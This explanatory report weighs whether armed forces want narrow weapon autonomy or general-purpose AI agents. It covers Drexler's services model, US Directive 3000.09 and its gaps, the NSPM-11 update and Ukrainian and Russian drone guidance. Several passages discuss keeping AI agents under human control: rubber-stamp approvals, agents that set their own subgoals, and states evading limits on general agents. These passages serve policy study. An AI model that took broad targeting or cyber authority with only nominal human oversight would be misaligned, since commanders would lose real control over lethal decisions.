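# Do militaries want narrow weapon autonomy or general-purpose AI agents?

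## The two views and the terms they use

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to steer weapons and to help officers decide what the weapons should do. The two uses call for different software. For example, the pilot of a small attack drone picks out a vehicle on a screen, and for the last seconds of flight the onboard software keeps the vehicle in view and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link fails. An AI system told to "prepare options for defending this port" has to work out who might attack and from where, find out which ships, guns and troops are available, check how long their fuel would last, and write several plans for a commander. The drone's software does one task, while the planning system may need to do more kinds of task than anyone could list in advance.

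The drone has narrow autonomy, which is the ability to perform one bounded function, such as navigating or tracking a target, without an operator. The port planner is a general-purpose agent, an AI system that takes a goal in ordinary language, plans its own steps, uses tools such as databases and maps, and works across many kinds of task. Most current general-purpose agents run on a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text.

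Armed forces might be content with narrow autonomy because they value predictability and command control. But their headquarters spend much of their time on work that has no fixed form, so there is also reason to expect demand for general-purpose agents. The question matters outside defence ministries because one influential view of safe advanced AI depends on the world getting by with bounded systems.

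### Human control and breadth of task

The usual vocabulary of military autonomy measures a different thing, namely how much a person does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short guide for members of the US Congress, sets out three categories. With a human in the loop, a person starts each action: the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. "Fire and forget" missiles belong here, and so does the drone above, since its pilot chose the vehicle. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets on its own once someone has activated it. The categories come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. (The department, or Pentagon, has also used the name Department of War since September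 2025.)

A person's role and a system's breadth can vary independently. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles is very narrow, but it may fire without anyone approving each shot. The port planner is broad, and it may only write, with an officer reading every page. Public debate often confuses role with breadth. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely conflate semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised weapons, fully autonomous weapons and "agentic warfare".

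The word "agent" doesn't show how general a system is either. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) describes agents as AI entities that perform tasks for a user, such as running a scheduled search or an email campaign. A scheduled search is one bounded task, so a contract for "agents" may buy software about as narrow as the drone's.

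Both kinds of software are used in the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The drone's guidance covers a few seconds of one step. An orchestration layer, software that combines sensor data and assigns tasks to many weapons and vehicles, can cover most of the chain. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, places the lethal decision in the orchestration layer and not in "the thing that flies". If that is right, counting narrow drones is a poor way to measure how much an armed force has delegated. The orchestration layer isn't necessarily a general agent, though, because it may only match targets to weapons very fast.

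### What a staff does

A staff consists of the officers who gather information, plan and write orders for a commander. They do not command, as USIP's *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations* explains, though with authorization they may issue orders in the commander's name. (USIP is the United States Institute of Peace.)

American staffs number their sections by function. *The General Staff System*, from the US Army special operations history site ARSOF History, lists six for the Army: personnel (1), intelligence (2), operations and training (3), logistics (4), civil-military operations (5) and signals (6). Larger staffs may have up to nine. A letter before the number shows the kind of headquarters, with S for a brigade or smaller, G for a division or larger, and J for a headquarters that joins several services, so a "J2" is a joint intelligence section. Planning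 has no number in this list, but the USIP guide puts it with operations.

For the port, the intelligence section would estimate the likely attacks. Operations would propose where to put troops and air defenses, and logistics would say which proposals the ammunition stocks could support. Civil-military operations would have to talk to the harbor authority about moving merchant ships. An older US Army manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*, lays out the planning as a sequence. The staff receives and analyzes the mission, then develops courses of action, the alternative plans the commander will choose from. It analyzes and compares them, the commander approves one, and the staff writes the orders. Warning orders go out along the way so that units can start getting ready.

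Some of these steps look like bounded tasks. Software could compare the fuel needs of three finished plans without knowing much else. Mission analysis is harder to define as a bounded task because it begins with deciding what the problem is. Much of the disagreement over military demand is about how much of a staff's day resembles the fuel comparison rather than mission analysis.

### Drexler's services model

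Military demand could upset the picture of AI that the engineer Eric Drexler set out at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) objects to the habit of imagining advanced AI as one powerful agent with its own goals. It observes that AI systems come out of research and development and provide services, meaning that they perform a defined task on request, within bounded time and resources, and then stop. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can take over more and more of it. The range of services then grows until it includes developing new services. At that point a person can ask for almost anything, and the system as a whole can build whatever services are missing. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services". The collection as a whole is general, but no single component needs to be. His favorite example was translation, where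 a system might draw on vast knowledge of history and chemistry and still only turn one text into another.

In this model, agents are optional products. A self-driving car plans and acts, and Drexler readily called it an agent. He thought a general, self-modifying agent with open-ended goals was unnecessary, and wrote that military competition does not in itself call for one. In an earlier talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2018), he had applied the idea to war as a hard case. Tactical agents would fight at machine speed on bounded tasks. Above them, planning systems would offer leaders a range of options, each with a different balance of damage to the enemy, civilian deaths and effect on international opinion. The leaders would choose, because they would not want to give up their power. On this account, the port planner is a service if it delivers three plans and stops, however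 much it knows, but not if it runs for months, rewrites its own plans and sends orders to the harbor batteries. The gap between these uses is now rather small, because the same language model can do either.

Drexler did not think a services world would last on its own. In such a world, people get advanced AI as many bounded services instead of general agents with lasting goals. Comprehensive services could build dangerous agents "absent imposed constraints", and he expected somebody to build them unless others actively prevented it. A lasting services world therefore needs a limit on general agents that states accept. A defense ministry that believes such agents win wars has a strong motive to refuse the limit or cheat on it, and military secrecy would help it cheat. A holdout, meaning a state that refuses or breaks the limit, gives its rivals a reason to do the same. If armed forces are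 content with bounded systems, the institutions best placed to break the limit would lose little by keeping it. Whether services can do everything that agents do is a separate dispute.

### The case for narrow systems

The first view starts from the principle that an officer must answer for a strike that kills the wrong people. When the Department of Defense announced the 2023 version of its directive on autonomous weapons, it said the duty of care falls on those who authorize, direct or operate the weapon. An officer can only carry that duty for a weapon whose behavior is known within limits, and testing establishes those limits. Testers of the drone's guidance can vary the light, the weather, the camouflage and the speed of the vehicle, and count the misses. They cannot list the conditions to test for an agent that may receive a task tomorrow that nobody thought of today. Drexler made the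 same point from the engineering side, arguing that stable products with a specific purpose lend themselves to thorough testing before deployment. The directive also calls for fresh testing when a weapon's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, so an agent whose underlying model changes every few months would be in testing almost all the time.

As part of military discipline, soldiers learn to act in ways neighboring units can predict, because a unit that takes a clever route nobody ordered may walk into its own side's artillery fire. An AI agent that improvises creates the same danger.

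Many armies also teach mission command, under which a commander states the purpose and leaves subordinates to find the means. This counts against the first view, because it is close to how one instructs an agent and shows that armed forces do not value obedience alone. But armies give this freedom to officers whom they have trained for years and can put on trial, and neither is true of software. I think the first view still holds in a weaker form, since armies may give an agent similar freedom once they have some substitute for knowing an officer for years.

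### The case for general agents

The second view starts from a problem in military headquarters. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025), Benjamin Jensen, who directs the Futures Lab at CSIS, wrote that headquarters have grown to handle more information and more decisions, and that each added officer contributes less and makes coordination harder. A set of bounded tools would leave much of this problem in place, because someone would still have to carry the intelligence tool's answer to the logistics tool and notice when the two no longer fit the plan. This coordination is a large part of staff officers' work, and software that can do it has to work across all the staff sections. Two authors writing in War on the Rocks expect agents to appear within a few years as planners, logisticians, intelligence officers and operators. In *Beyond Linear Planning*, Liikola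 and Blomvall (2025) expect groups of cooperating agents to change the step-by-step planning sequence.

Competition for speed adds to the pressure. Jensen and Strohmeyer argue in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* that AI can cut decision times from days to minutes, and that large central staffs make good targets for Chinese cyberattacks and long-range strikes. They compared three designs for a smaller, AI-enabled staff and judged the one they call "Adaptive" the most effective and resilient. The Pentagon's AI office supported the study, and Strohmeyer works for the company Scale AI, so the study is better evidence of what advocates want than of how such staffs would perform in war. Even these advocates would keep experienced officers to check the AI's recommendations and take over if the networks fail.

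The competitive argument is now part of official policy. In its January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) told its leaders to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose behavior does not fully match what people intend. Anyone who accepts that ranking of risks would no longer see the testing problem as a reason to wait. The department also asked for the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

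Drexler answered that the argument from speed holds for tactics, such as launching defensive missiles, but much less for strategy, where leaders have time to choose among good options. Staff work falls between the two. A plan for the port may be due in six hours, which is too little time for a staff to plan thoroughly but enough for a person to read what the software produced. The need for speed gives a commander a reason to want options sooner, but much less reason to let the software choose among them.

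Both views can be right about different parts of the same military. A force might use narrow autonomy in its weapons and general-purpose agents throughout its headquarters.

### What counts as evidence

Different parts of a military want different things, and the evidence of what they want is in the military's rules, its purchases and how it uses what it has bought.

Rules show what leaders are willing to formally endorse, but they don't cover everything. The Congressional Research Service notes that Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so its lack of a clause on port planners doesn't indicate whether the Pentagon wants them.

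Purchases are harder to fake than statements because they cost money. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai see American purchases shifting from separate projects, such as image recognition, to leading commercial models connected to operational data on classified networks. But a purchase may be an experiment, and buyers and sellers both tend to overstate its importance. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a June 2026 press release from the Department of War, promises agents that continuously scan intelligence and offer commanders options within seconds, and says they do not select or strike targets. The release is evidence that the department wants such agents and wants to be seen to have them, but not yet that any commander relies on them.

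How militaries use AI is the best evidence of what they want, but it is also the hardest to get because armed forces hide most of it. Trials are easier to find, but they show interest rather than routine use in combat. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (July 2026) reported an experiment at Fort Irwin, California, with COA-GPT, software that helps soldiers plan. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian Army major who examined the same system, credits AI with a faster tempo, more courses of action and a lighter mental load on the staff, though he has reservations.

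Since labels are unreliable, four questions serve to place any given system between the drone and the port planner.

1. **How many kinds of task does it do?** The drone's guidance does one. The port planner moves between intelligence, logistics and drafting.
2. **Who sets its goal?** The pilot picks the vehicle. A commander sets the port planner's overall goal, but the agent sets many of the smaller ones on the way, and some of those may matter as much as the first.
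3. **How long does it run without approval?** For the drone the answer is seconds. An agent might work for an hour between checks, or watch the port for a month.
4. **What can it act on?** The drone can hit something, and only once. A planner may have access to nothing but a document, or it may be able to task a satellite, move supplies or pass a target to a battery.

A system can score high on one of these questions and low on another. A chatbot that handles any staff question and then stops is broad, but it remains a service in Drexler's sense. A missile defense system that runs for weeks and fires on its own is narrow, though dangerous. A services world would have to limit the agents that score high on several questions at once: those that do many kinds of task, partly set their own goals, work for long stretches without approval, and have the means to act on the world.

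## US Directive 3000.09: what it requires and what it leaves out

The US Defense Department has had written rules for autonomous weapons since November 2012, when it issued Directive 3000.09. It rewrote them in January 2023. The rules bind every part of the department but cover only weapons.

### How the directive sorts weapons

The directive sorts weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. The 2023 text defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. The classes follow the three human roles described earlier. A semi-autonomous weapon has a person in the loop, while an autonomous weapon selects its own targets once someone has activated it. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous even with a person on the loop, and calls it operator-supervised if that person can end an engagement before the damage becomes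 unacceptable. A ship's gun that selects and shoots down missiles by itself is therefore an autonomous weapon, even if a sailor can switch it off.

A semi-autonomous weapon may use software to find and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer to the target. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than only individual targets, but a type of tank doesn't count as a group. An order to attack "any tank of this model" therefore leaves the selection to the weapon, unlike an order to attack "that column on the coast road." Other governments may draw the line elsewhere, since the Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

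### No ban, and no required person in the loop

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike, though people often believe it does, including some officers. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human "within the decision cycle" to authorize an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". When the 2023 version came out, the trade publication Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

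The directive requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not say what level is appropriate, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase still has no clear definition. Reviewers have to look for room for judgment in how people will plan for and use the weapon. A commander can therefore exercise judgment well before the shot, by deciding whether to use the weapon and where, when and against what. For example, the captain who switches on the ship's gun makes one judgment that covers many shots.

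A judgment made in advance is useful only if the weapon stays within it, so the directive requires a weapon to finish its engagements within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get new input from an operator. The 2012 version limited only the time, and the Department of Defense added the area in 2023. The directive doesn't give a number for either limit, so a munition might search for targets for ten minutes or, if its commander intended it, for days.

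Pentagon officials sometimes promise more than the directive requires. In June 2026, Bloomberg revealed a new targeting doctrine that foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it. An official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That may well describe current practice, but another official could change that practice without violating the directive.

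American diplomats have also resisted stricter rules at the UN. According to *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, the Ukrainian news agency UNN's summary of Washington Post reporting, the US and Russian delegations got several safeguards removed from a draft during negotiations. One would have required a person to verify a target chosen by AI before a strike. Others would have required weapons to operate "predictably" and "reliably". These removals count against the view that armed forces value predictability above all, although a government can refuse an international duty and still hold its own weapons to the same standard.

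### Testing and the two senior reviews

The directive is vague about human judgment but sets detailed engineering requirements. Realistic tests must show that a weapon works as expected against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures, and testers must look for unanticipated emergent behavior. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Relevant staff must also be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources, a requirement that would be hard to meet for a weapon that ran on a large language model.

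The Pentagon does not expect even narrow weapons to be perfectly predictable. The directive's 2012 version said that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated, but the 2023 version changed the standard to "sufficient confidence". Its glossary adds that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. An unpredictable general agent could in principle meet this standard if its users had enough evidence of how it behaves.

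Most autonomous weapons designed to attack also need two rounds of approval from senior officials. The first comes before formal development, which begins roughly when a program has a preliminary design and has reduced its main technical risks. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check whether the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps to limits of time and area, and accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets. They also check that there is a testing plan and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

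The other approval comes before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. By then the officials need results, not just plans. They must have a completed legal review and evidence that operators understand the weapon's limits and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior.

An approval covers only what the officials examined. Developers need new approvals, before development and again before fielding, if they substantially change the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments or targets, or if the countermeasures they expect from the enemy change substantially. General agents fit this rule badly because, without a fixed list of missions and environments, officials would have nothing definite to approve and no baseline for judging the next version.

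Four groups of weapons skip the senior reviews, though not the testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or platforms with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels, a group that the Pentagon added in 2023
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as some forms of electronic attack do

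The defensive exemptions apply only when the targets are objects, such as incoming missiles. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons that select people as targets, but they must go through the reviews.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. The 2012 version did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the services to have lawyers review every weapon they buy or modify.

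It is hard to know how strict the reviews are in practice. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outside reactions to the new text varied. Breaking Defense reported that advocates and experts found it helpful, because it added a flowchart and a working group to guide developers and imposed no major new limits. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the Pentagon wanted to make it easier to bring such weapons into its arsenal. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the text an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. These readings are compatible, since more weapons will get through a procedure that developers find easier to follow.

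### What falls outside

The directive leaves out mines, unexploded ordnance, and munitions that either have no guidance or need an operator to steer them by hand. It also leaves out platforms that carry no weapons, and tools for operations in cyberspace, however autonomous they are. In 2023 the Department of Defense also excluded systems that are not weapon systems. The 2012 version was about weapons too, so this may have changed little in practice, but it made it clearer that the directive does not cover planning software.

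Directive 3000.09's exclusion of cyberspace matters a lot for general agents. An agent that breaks into an enemy network, explores it and decides which machines to shut down would do many kinds of task, set its own smaller goals, run for a long time and cause real damage. It would therefore score high on all four of the questions that separate the drone from the port planner. Other rules may restrain such an agent, but the directive doesn't. It also doesn't cover an unarmed scout drone that roams a coastline for days without instructions.

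### A loitering munition and a planning agent

A loitering munition is a small flying bomb that circles over an area until it has a target. If an operator watches its video, chooses a truck and lets the software steer the last few hundred meters, the munition is semi-autonomous under the directive, and no senior official has to review it. The same is true if the operator sends it after a particular column of trucks and times the launch so that its sensor is unlikely to pick up any other vehicles.

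Now suppose the operator tells the munition to destroy any rocket launcher it finds within ten square kilometers during the next forty minutes. The operator has specified a type of target rather than a particular one, so the munition selects the target itself. That makes it autonomous, and it needs both reviews. If the operator watches and can call off the dive, the munition is operator-supervised, but it still needs the reviews because it is attacking rather than defending. When the forty minutes are up, it must stop or ask for instructions.

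A munition might also operate semi-autonomously until it loses its radio link and then choose a target alone. The 2012 directive explicitly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to prevent this. The 2023 version has a similar effect indirectly, by limiting the semi-autonomous exemption to weapons with no intended autonomous mode.

A planning agent might read intelligence reports, drone video and ammunition records, and every hour give a commander a ranked list of targets with a suitable weapon for each. An officer would then approve the list and send it to an artillery battery. If the Pentagon treats the agent as staff software rather than a weapon system, nothing in Directive 3000.09 would apply to it, including the requirement for realistic testing and the limits on time and area.

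The Pentagon could instead treat the agent as part of a weapon system, perhaps because it passes approved targets straight to the guns. The directive would then apply, but the agent would probably count as semi-autonomous, because the definition of that term expressly allows software to point out potential targets as long as the operator decides which ones to select. The agent would need testing but would still not need the senior reviews, even though it could influence more strikes in a day than the munition does in its only flight.

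Much then depends on the officer's approval. If the list has forty targets and the officer has ten minutes, each target gets fifteen seconds. The directive doesn't require a minimum time for the decision or a test of whether the officer could have decided differently. It would require the senior reviews if the agent could send targets to the guns without a person's approval, because the agent and the guns together would then select and engage targets. So the directive limits what software can do without a person when force is used, but it doesn't separately limit how many kinds of task the software does before then.

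### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers AI in national security. It gives the secretary of war 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and orders yearly reviews after that. It cites the rapid change in AI capabilities and the need for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The order to update the directive also shows that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy had not repealed it or its human-judgment standard, and the Arms Control Association still treated the standard as established policy that summer.

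The 90 days for the update ended on September 3. No revised text had come to light by December 2, though the Pentagon may have finished the update without publishing it. Until a text appears, claims that the new version keeps or drops the human-judgment standard, the reviews or the exclusions have no sound basis. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) said only that the order "could" signal a major change in policy.

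The rest of the memorandum favors general systems more than the 2023 directive does. It calls for the most advanced commercial models to be "broadly available to national security professionals without delay", and it defines robustness as keeping up performance under varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. The 2023 directive incorporates an older principle under which the department's AI has "explicit, well-defined uses" and testers check it within those uses. But a buyer who wants a port planner also has good reason to care about performance outside the intended conditions, since an attack on the port would create such conditions. The White House also ordered a separate policy for AI in national security systems within the same 90 days, and rules for planning agents could just as well go in that policy. The memorandum also requires that AI suppliers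 be unable to block or disable a system that the forces depend on, and Crowell & Moring read the memorandum as ordering the end of contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their models.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has kept speeding up approvals for particular kinds of weapon. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order on anti-drone systems that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on September 28. Lawyers should review such a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need, and officials are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using it. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Non-weapon systems, such as passive sensors, do not need extensive review. The order covers only anti-drone defenses, but like the 2023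 directive, it ties approval to a known system in a known use and reserves heavy scrutiny for weapons.

The Pentagon is also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its scattered drone programs. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported target dates for naming a commander, creating careers in robotics and asking Congress for buying powers, with the command due to start work by October 1, 2027. The milestones she described did not include a new directive. The command's approved mission is to field cheap uncrewed forces in large numbers, and the mission's published wording does not mention general agents.

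### Should target-selecting software count as a weapon?

The order for an update revived an argument about definitions. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS proposed treating the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. By "kill chain" it meant the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets, and decides when and what to strike. Regulation, doctrine and training would have to follow the new definition. Just Security argued in July 2026 that the directive needs no overhaul and that the Pentagon should use the update to tighten its existing definitions. It warned that the current confusion over terms could lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy weapons.

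The CSIS proposal addresses a gap in the directive. In the planning agent example, the directive fully covers the guns that carry out the decision, but it may not cover the software where most of the reasoning about whom to strike happens. If the Pentagon counted that software as a weapon, testers would have to examine it under realistic conditions, and its users would need controls they understood.

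But the proposal would achieve less than it seems to if the rest of the directive stayed the same. An agent that recommends targets for an officer to approve would become a semi-autonomous weapon, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. Only software that commits weapons to targets without approval would have to pass those reviews. To make the planning agent undergo them too, the Pentagon would also have to say when an officer's approval counts as selecting a target. That would require tighter definitions, so the two positions overlap more than they seem to.

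A broad definition of a weapon could cover any staff tool that influences targeting, including a language model that summarizes intelligence. If the department installs new commercial models within 30 days of their release, the target in its January strategy, officials would have to keep judging whether the change of model was substantial. They would either judge carelessly or make the staff wait for the new models. Narrower definitions would avoid this problem, but they would let the department delegate more and more of the targeting work to a general agent, as long as a person approved the result.

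### What the Senate proposed

Senators tried in June 2026 to put much of the directive into law. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons introduced a bill on June 8. Two days later the committee finished its draft of the annual defense policy bill for fiscal 2027. The Republican majority had accepted language in the draft that largely followed the Reed-Coons bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft also includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand had their own proposals.

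The committee's text would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and spell out part of what it requires. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, with a fail-safe that lets them take manual control. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its target selection. These records would be especially useful for the planning agent, if the final law covers it, because investigators could see why the agent put a building on the list. The text would also write the directive's review process into law and set up a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that systems work as anticipated, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

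The committee's text urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology and categorically bars AI from making only one decision, to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. The draft would also create a robotics command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* compared that section closely with the Pentagon's own plan.

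The secretary can rewrite a directive, but would need Congress to remove reviews that a law required. House and Senate negotiators were still working on the final bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. They could still drop the autonomy provisions. If they do, the provisions will probably return, because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and Reed is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

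### A preference for narrow weapons

For the weapons it covers, the 2023 directive favors narrow systems, though it doesn't explicitly limit the breadth of a weapon's software. Its requirements on testing, time, area and renewed approval are all much easier to meet for a machine with one job. A developer who wanted to put a general agent in sole charge of a weapon would have to tell three senior officials what it would do, where and against what, and return for approval whenever any of that changed. The officials might still approve it, or the deputy secretary might waive the reviews.

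The principle of "explicit, well-defined uses" applies to all of the department's AI, but such principles carry less force outside weapons, so they are weak evidence that the rest of the military shares the same preference. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and supporting tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets of responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo rather than a department instruction. The sample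 was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the Pentagon had also filled only three of the ten posts in the division that helps teach the tenets, and it was unlikely to fill the rest.

The Pentagon may have left planning agents out of the directive because it wanted them unrestricted, or because in 2012 and 2023 it was thinking about missiles and drones. For a services world, the useful part of the directive is its method of approving a system for a stated use and reviewing it again when the use changes. States could apply that method to general agents too. If they also copied the directive's scope, their shared limit would cover the loitering munition but not the port planner or the agent released into an enemy's network.

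## Drones in Ukraine, Russia and the United States

Drones are the strongest evidence for the view that armed forces are content with narrow autonomy, because armies have bought millions of them and used them in combat. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defense minister, put their share of battlefield strikes at 95 percent.

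Most of these machines have little autonomy. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely. The best-documented AI on such drones controls only the last part of the flight.

### How terminal guidance works

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by watching live video from its camera. The radio link often fails close to the target because hills and buildings block the signal, and portable jammers protect valuable vehicles out to 200 or 300 meters. Even a working link may deliver the video two or three seconds late, and a truck driving at 60 kilometers an hour covers 33 to 50 meters in that time.

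CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study, draws on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers. It describes how a pilot uses VGI-9, one of the most common guidance systems:

1. Before the mission, the pilot enters a PIN that unlocks the targeting function, so an enemy who captures the drone can't use it.
2. The pilot flies toward the target area while the screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the link. If the link weakens on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has passed the jammer.
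3. The pilot searches the video, with an enlarged view in one corner, and confirms a target by eye.
4. The pilot locks on to the target, and the onboard computer takes over the flying.
5. The software keeps the target in view and steers into it. If the link still works, the pilot can nudge the drone toward a weak spot in a tank's armor. If the link fails, the drone carries on and strikes.

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a comparable module, consisting of a camera and a small computer board, for about $50 to $100. Its software can follow a moving vehicle without any information about why the vehicle matters. One algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the vehicle's outline as it moves.

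People still choose where to search, decide what counts as a target and order the attack. Some drones carry software that helps with the search. The ZIR kit can pick out infantry, vehicles and artillery from a kilometer away, but in Ukrainian forces a person still decides whether to strike. Once a drone has locked on and lost its link, nobody can call it back, so the last human decision comes a little earlier than it would with a manually flown drone.

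### Hit rates and cost

CSIS's interviewees said that guidance raises the success rate of strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, and that a unit needs one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two claims are consistent, since a weapon that hits one time in eight takes eight attempts on average.

These numbers come from interviews rather than a controlled trial, and some of the people interviewed make the guidance systems. A "hit" means landing within a reasonable radius, which may disable a tank without destroying it. The gain also depends heavily on the pilot. Highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance, so their improvement is closer to twofold than to the three- or fourfold gain in the study's summary. Units may also save guided drones for large targets such as tanks and artillery, against which the software works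 best. The benefit is probably real, but much of it comes from replacing skill. A soldier can learn to use the automated functions in half an hour to a day, which matters a great deal to an army short of people.

Even this modest software was rare at first. Ukraine ordered about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, or 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it bought that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, cautioned that the 2024 figure might be too low. Breaking Defense (2025) reported her estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 drones to have AI guidance.

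Russia has put simple guidance on its cheapest aircraft. Volunteers first built the Molniya, a fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood, in garage workshops, and the government then paid to expand production. The Molniya's homing software follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without identifying it. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* gives an initial price of about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for the Lancet, a more sophisticated loitering munition. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model and 400 Lancets.

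More ambitious designs have done worse. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted swarms since 2021, including a combat aircraft that would direct up to ten smaller drones and reassign their tasks in flight. CSIS found no evidence that Russia had fielded any of these systems, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Kronshtadt's troubles show how hard it is for an elaborate design to compete with a cheap one that already works, but they don't prove that armies dislike broad systems, because sanctions and debt also contributed.

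### Russia's V2U

Russia's V2U loitering munition goes further than terminal guidance because it appears to choose targets after launch. It carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and has a range of about 40 to 60 kilometers. Ukraine's military intelligence service says the drone can search for and select targets on its own, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The service found that the drone carries a Jetson Orin, a compact computer from the American company Nvidia that can run neural networks on board.

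The early drones also carried a modem. An operator could have used it to fly one by video over a mobile network with a Ukrainian SIM card, according to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet Liga. CSIS says the drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still had modems, but those from October and November had no external communication system. Nobody could have steered the later drones or approved their targets in flight.

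However, the missing modem doesn't show how the drone chose its targets, because a drone that flew to a stored position and dived at whatever it found there would not need a modem either. The V2U probably does more, since it reportedly runs YOLOv5, a neural network that recognizes objects in images. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes it as very achievable for such a drone to recognize armored vehicles and howitzers, which look unlike anything else it is likely to see. But both armies also drive civilian vehicles to and from the front, which would be very hard for the drone to identify as military unless it saw uniformed soldiers get in.

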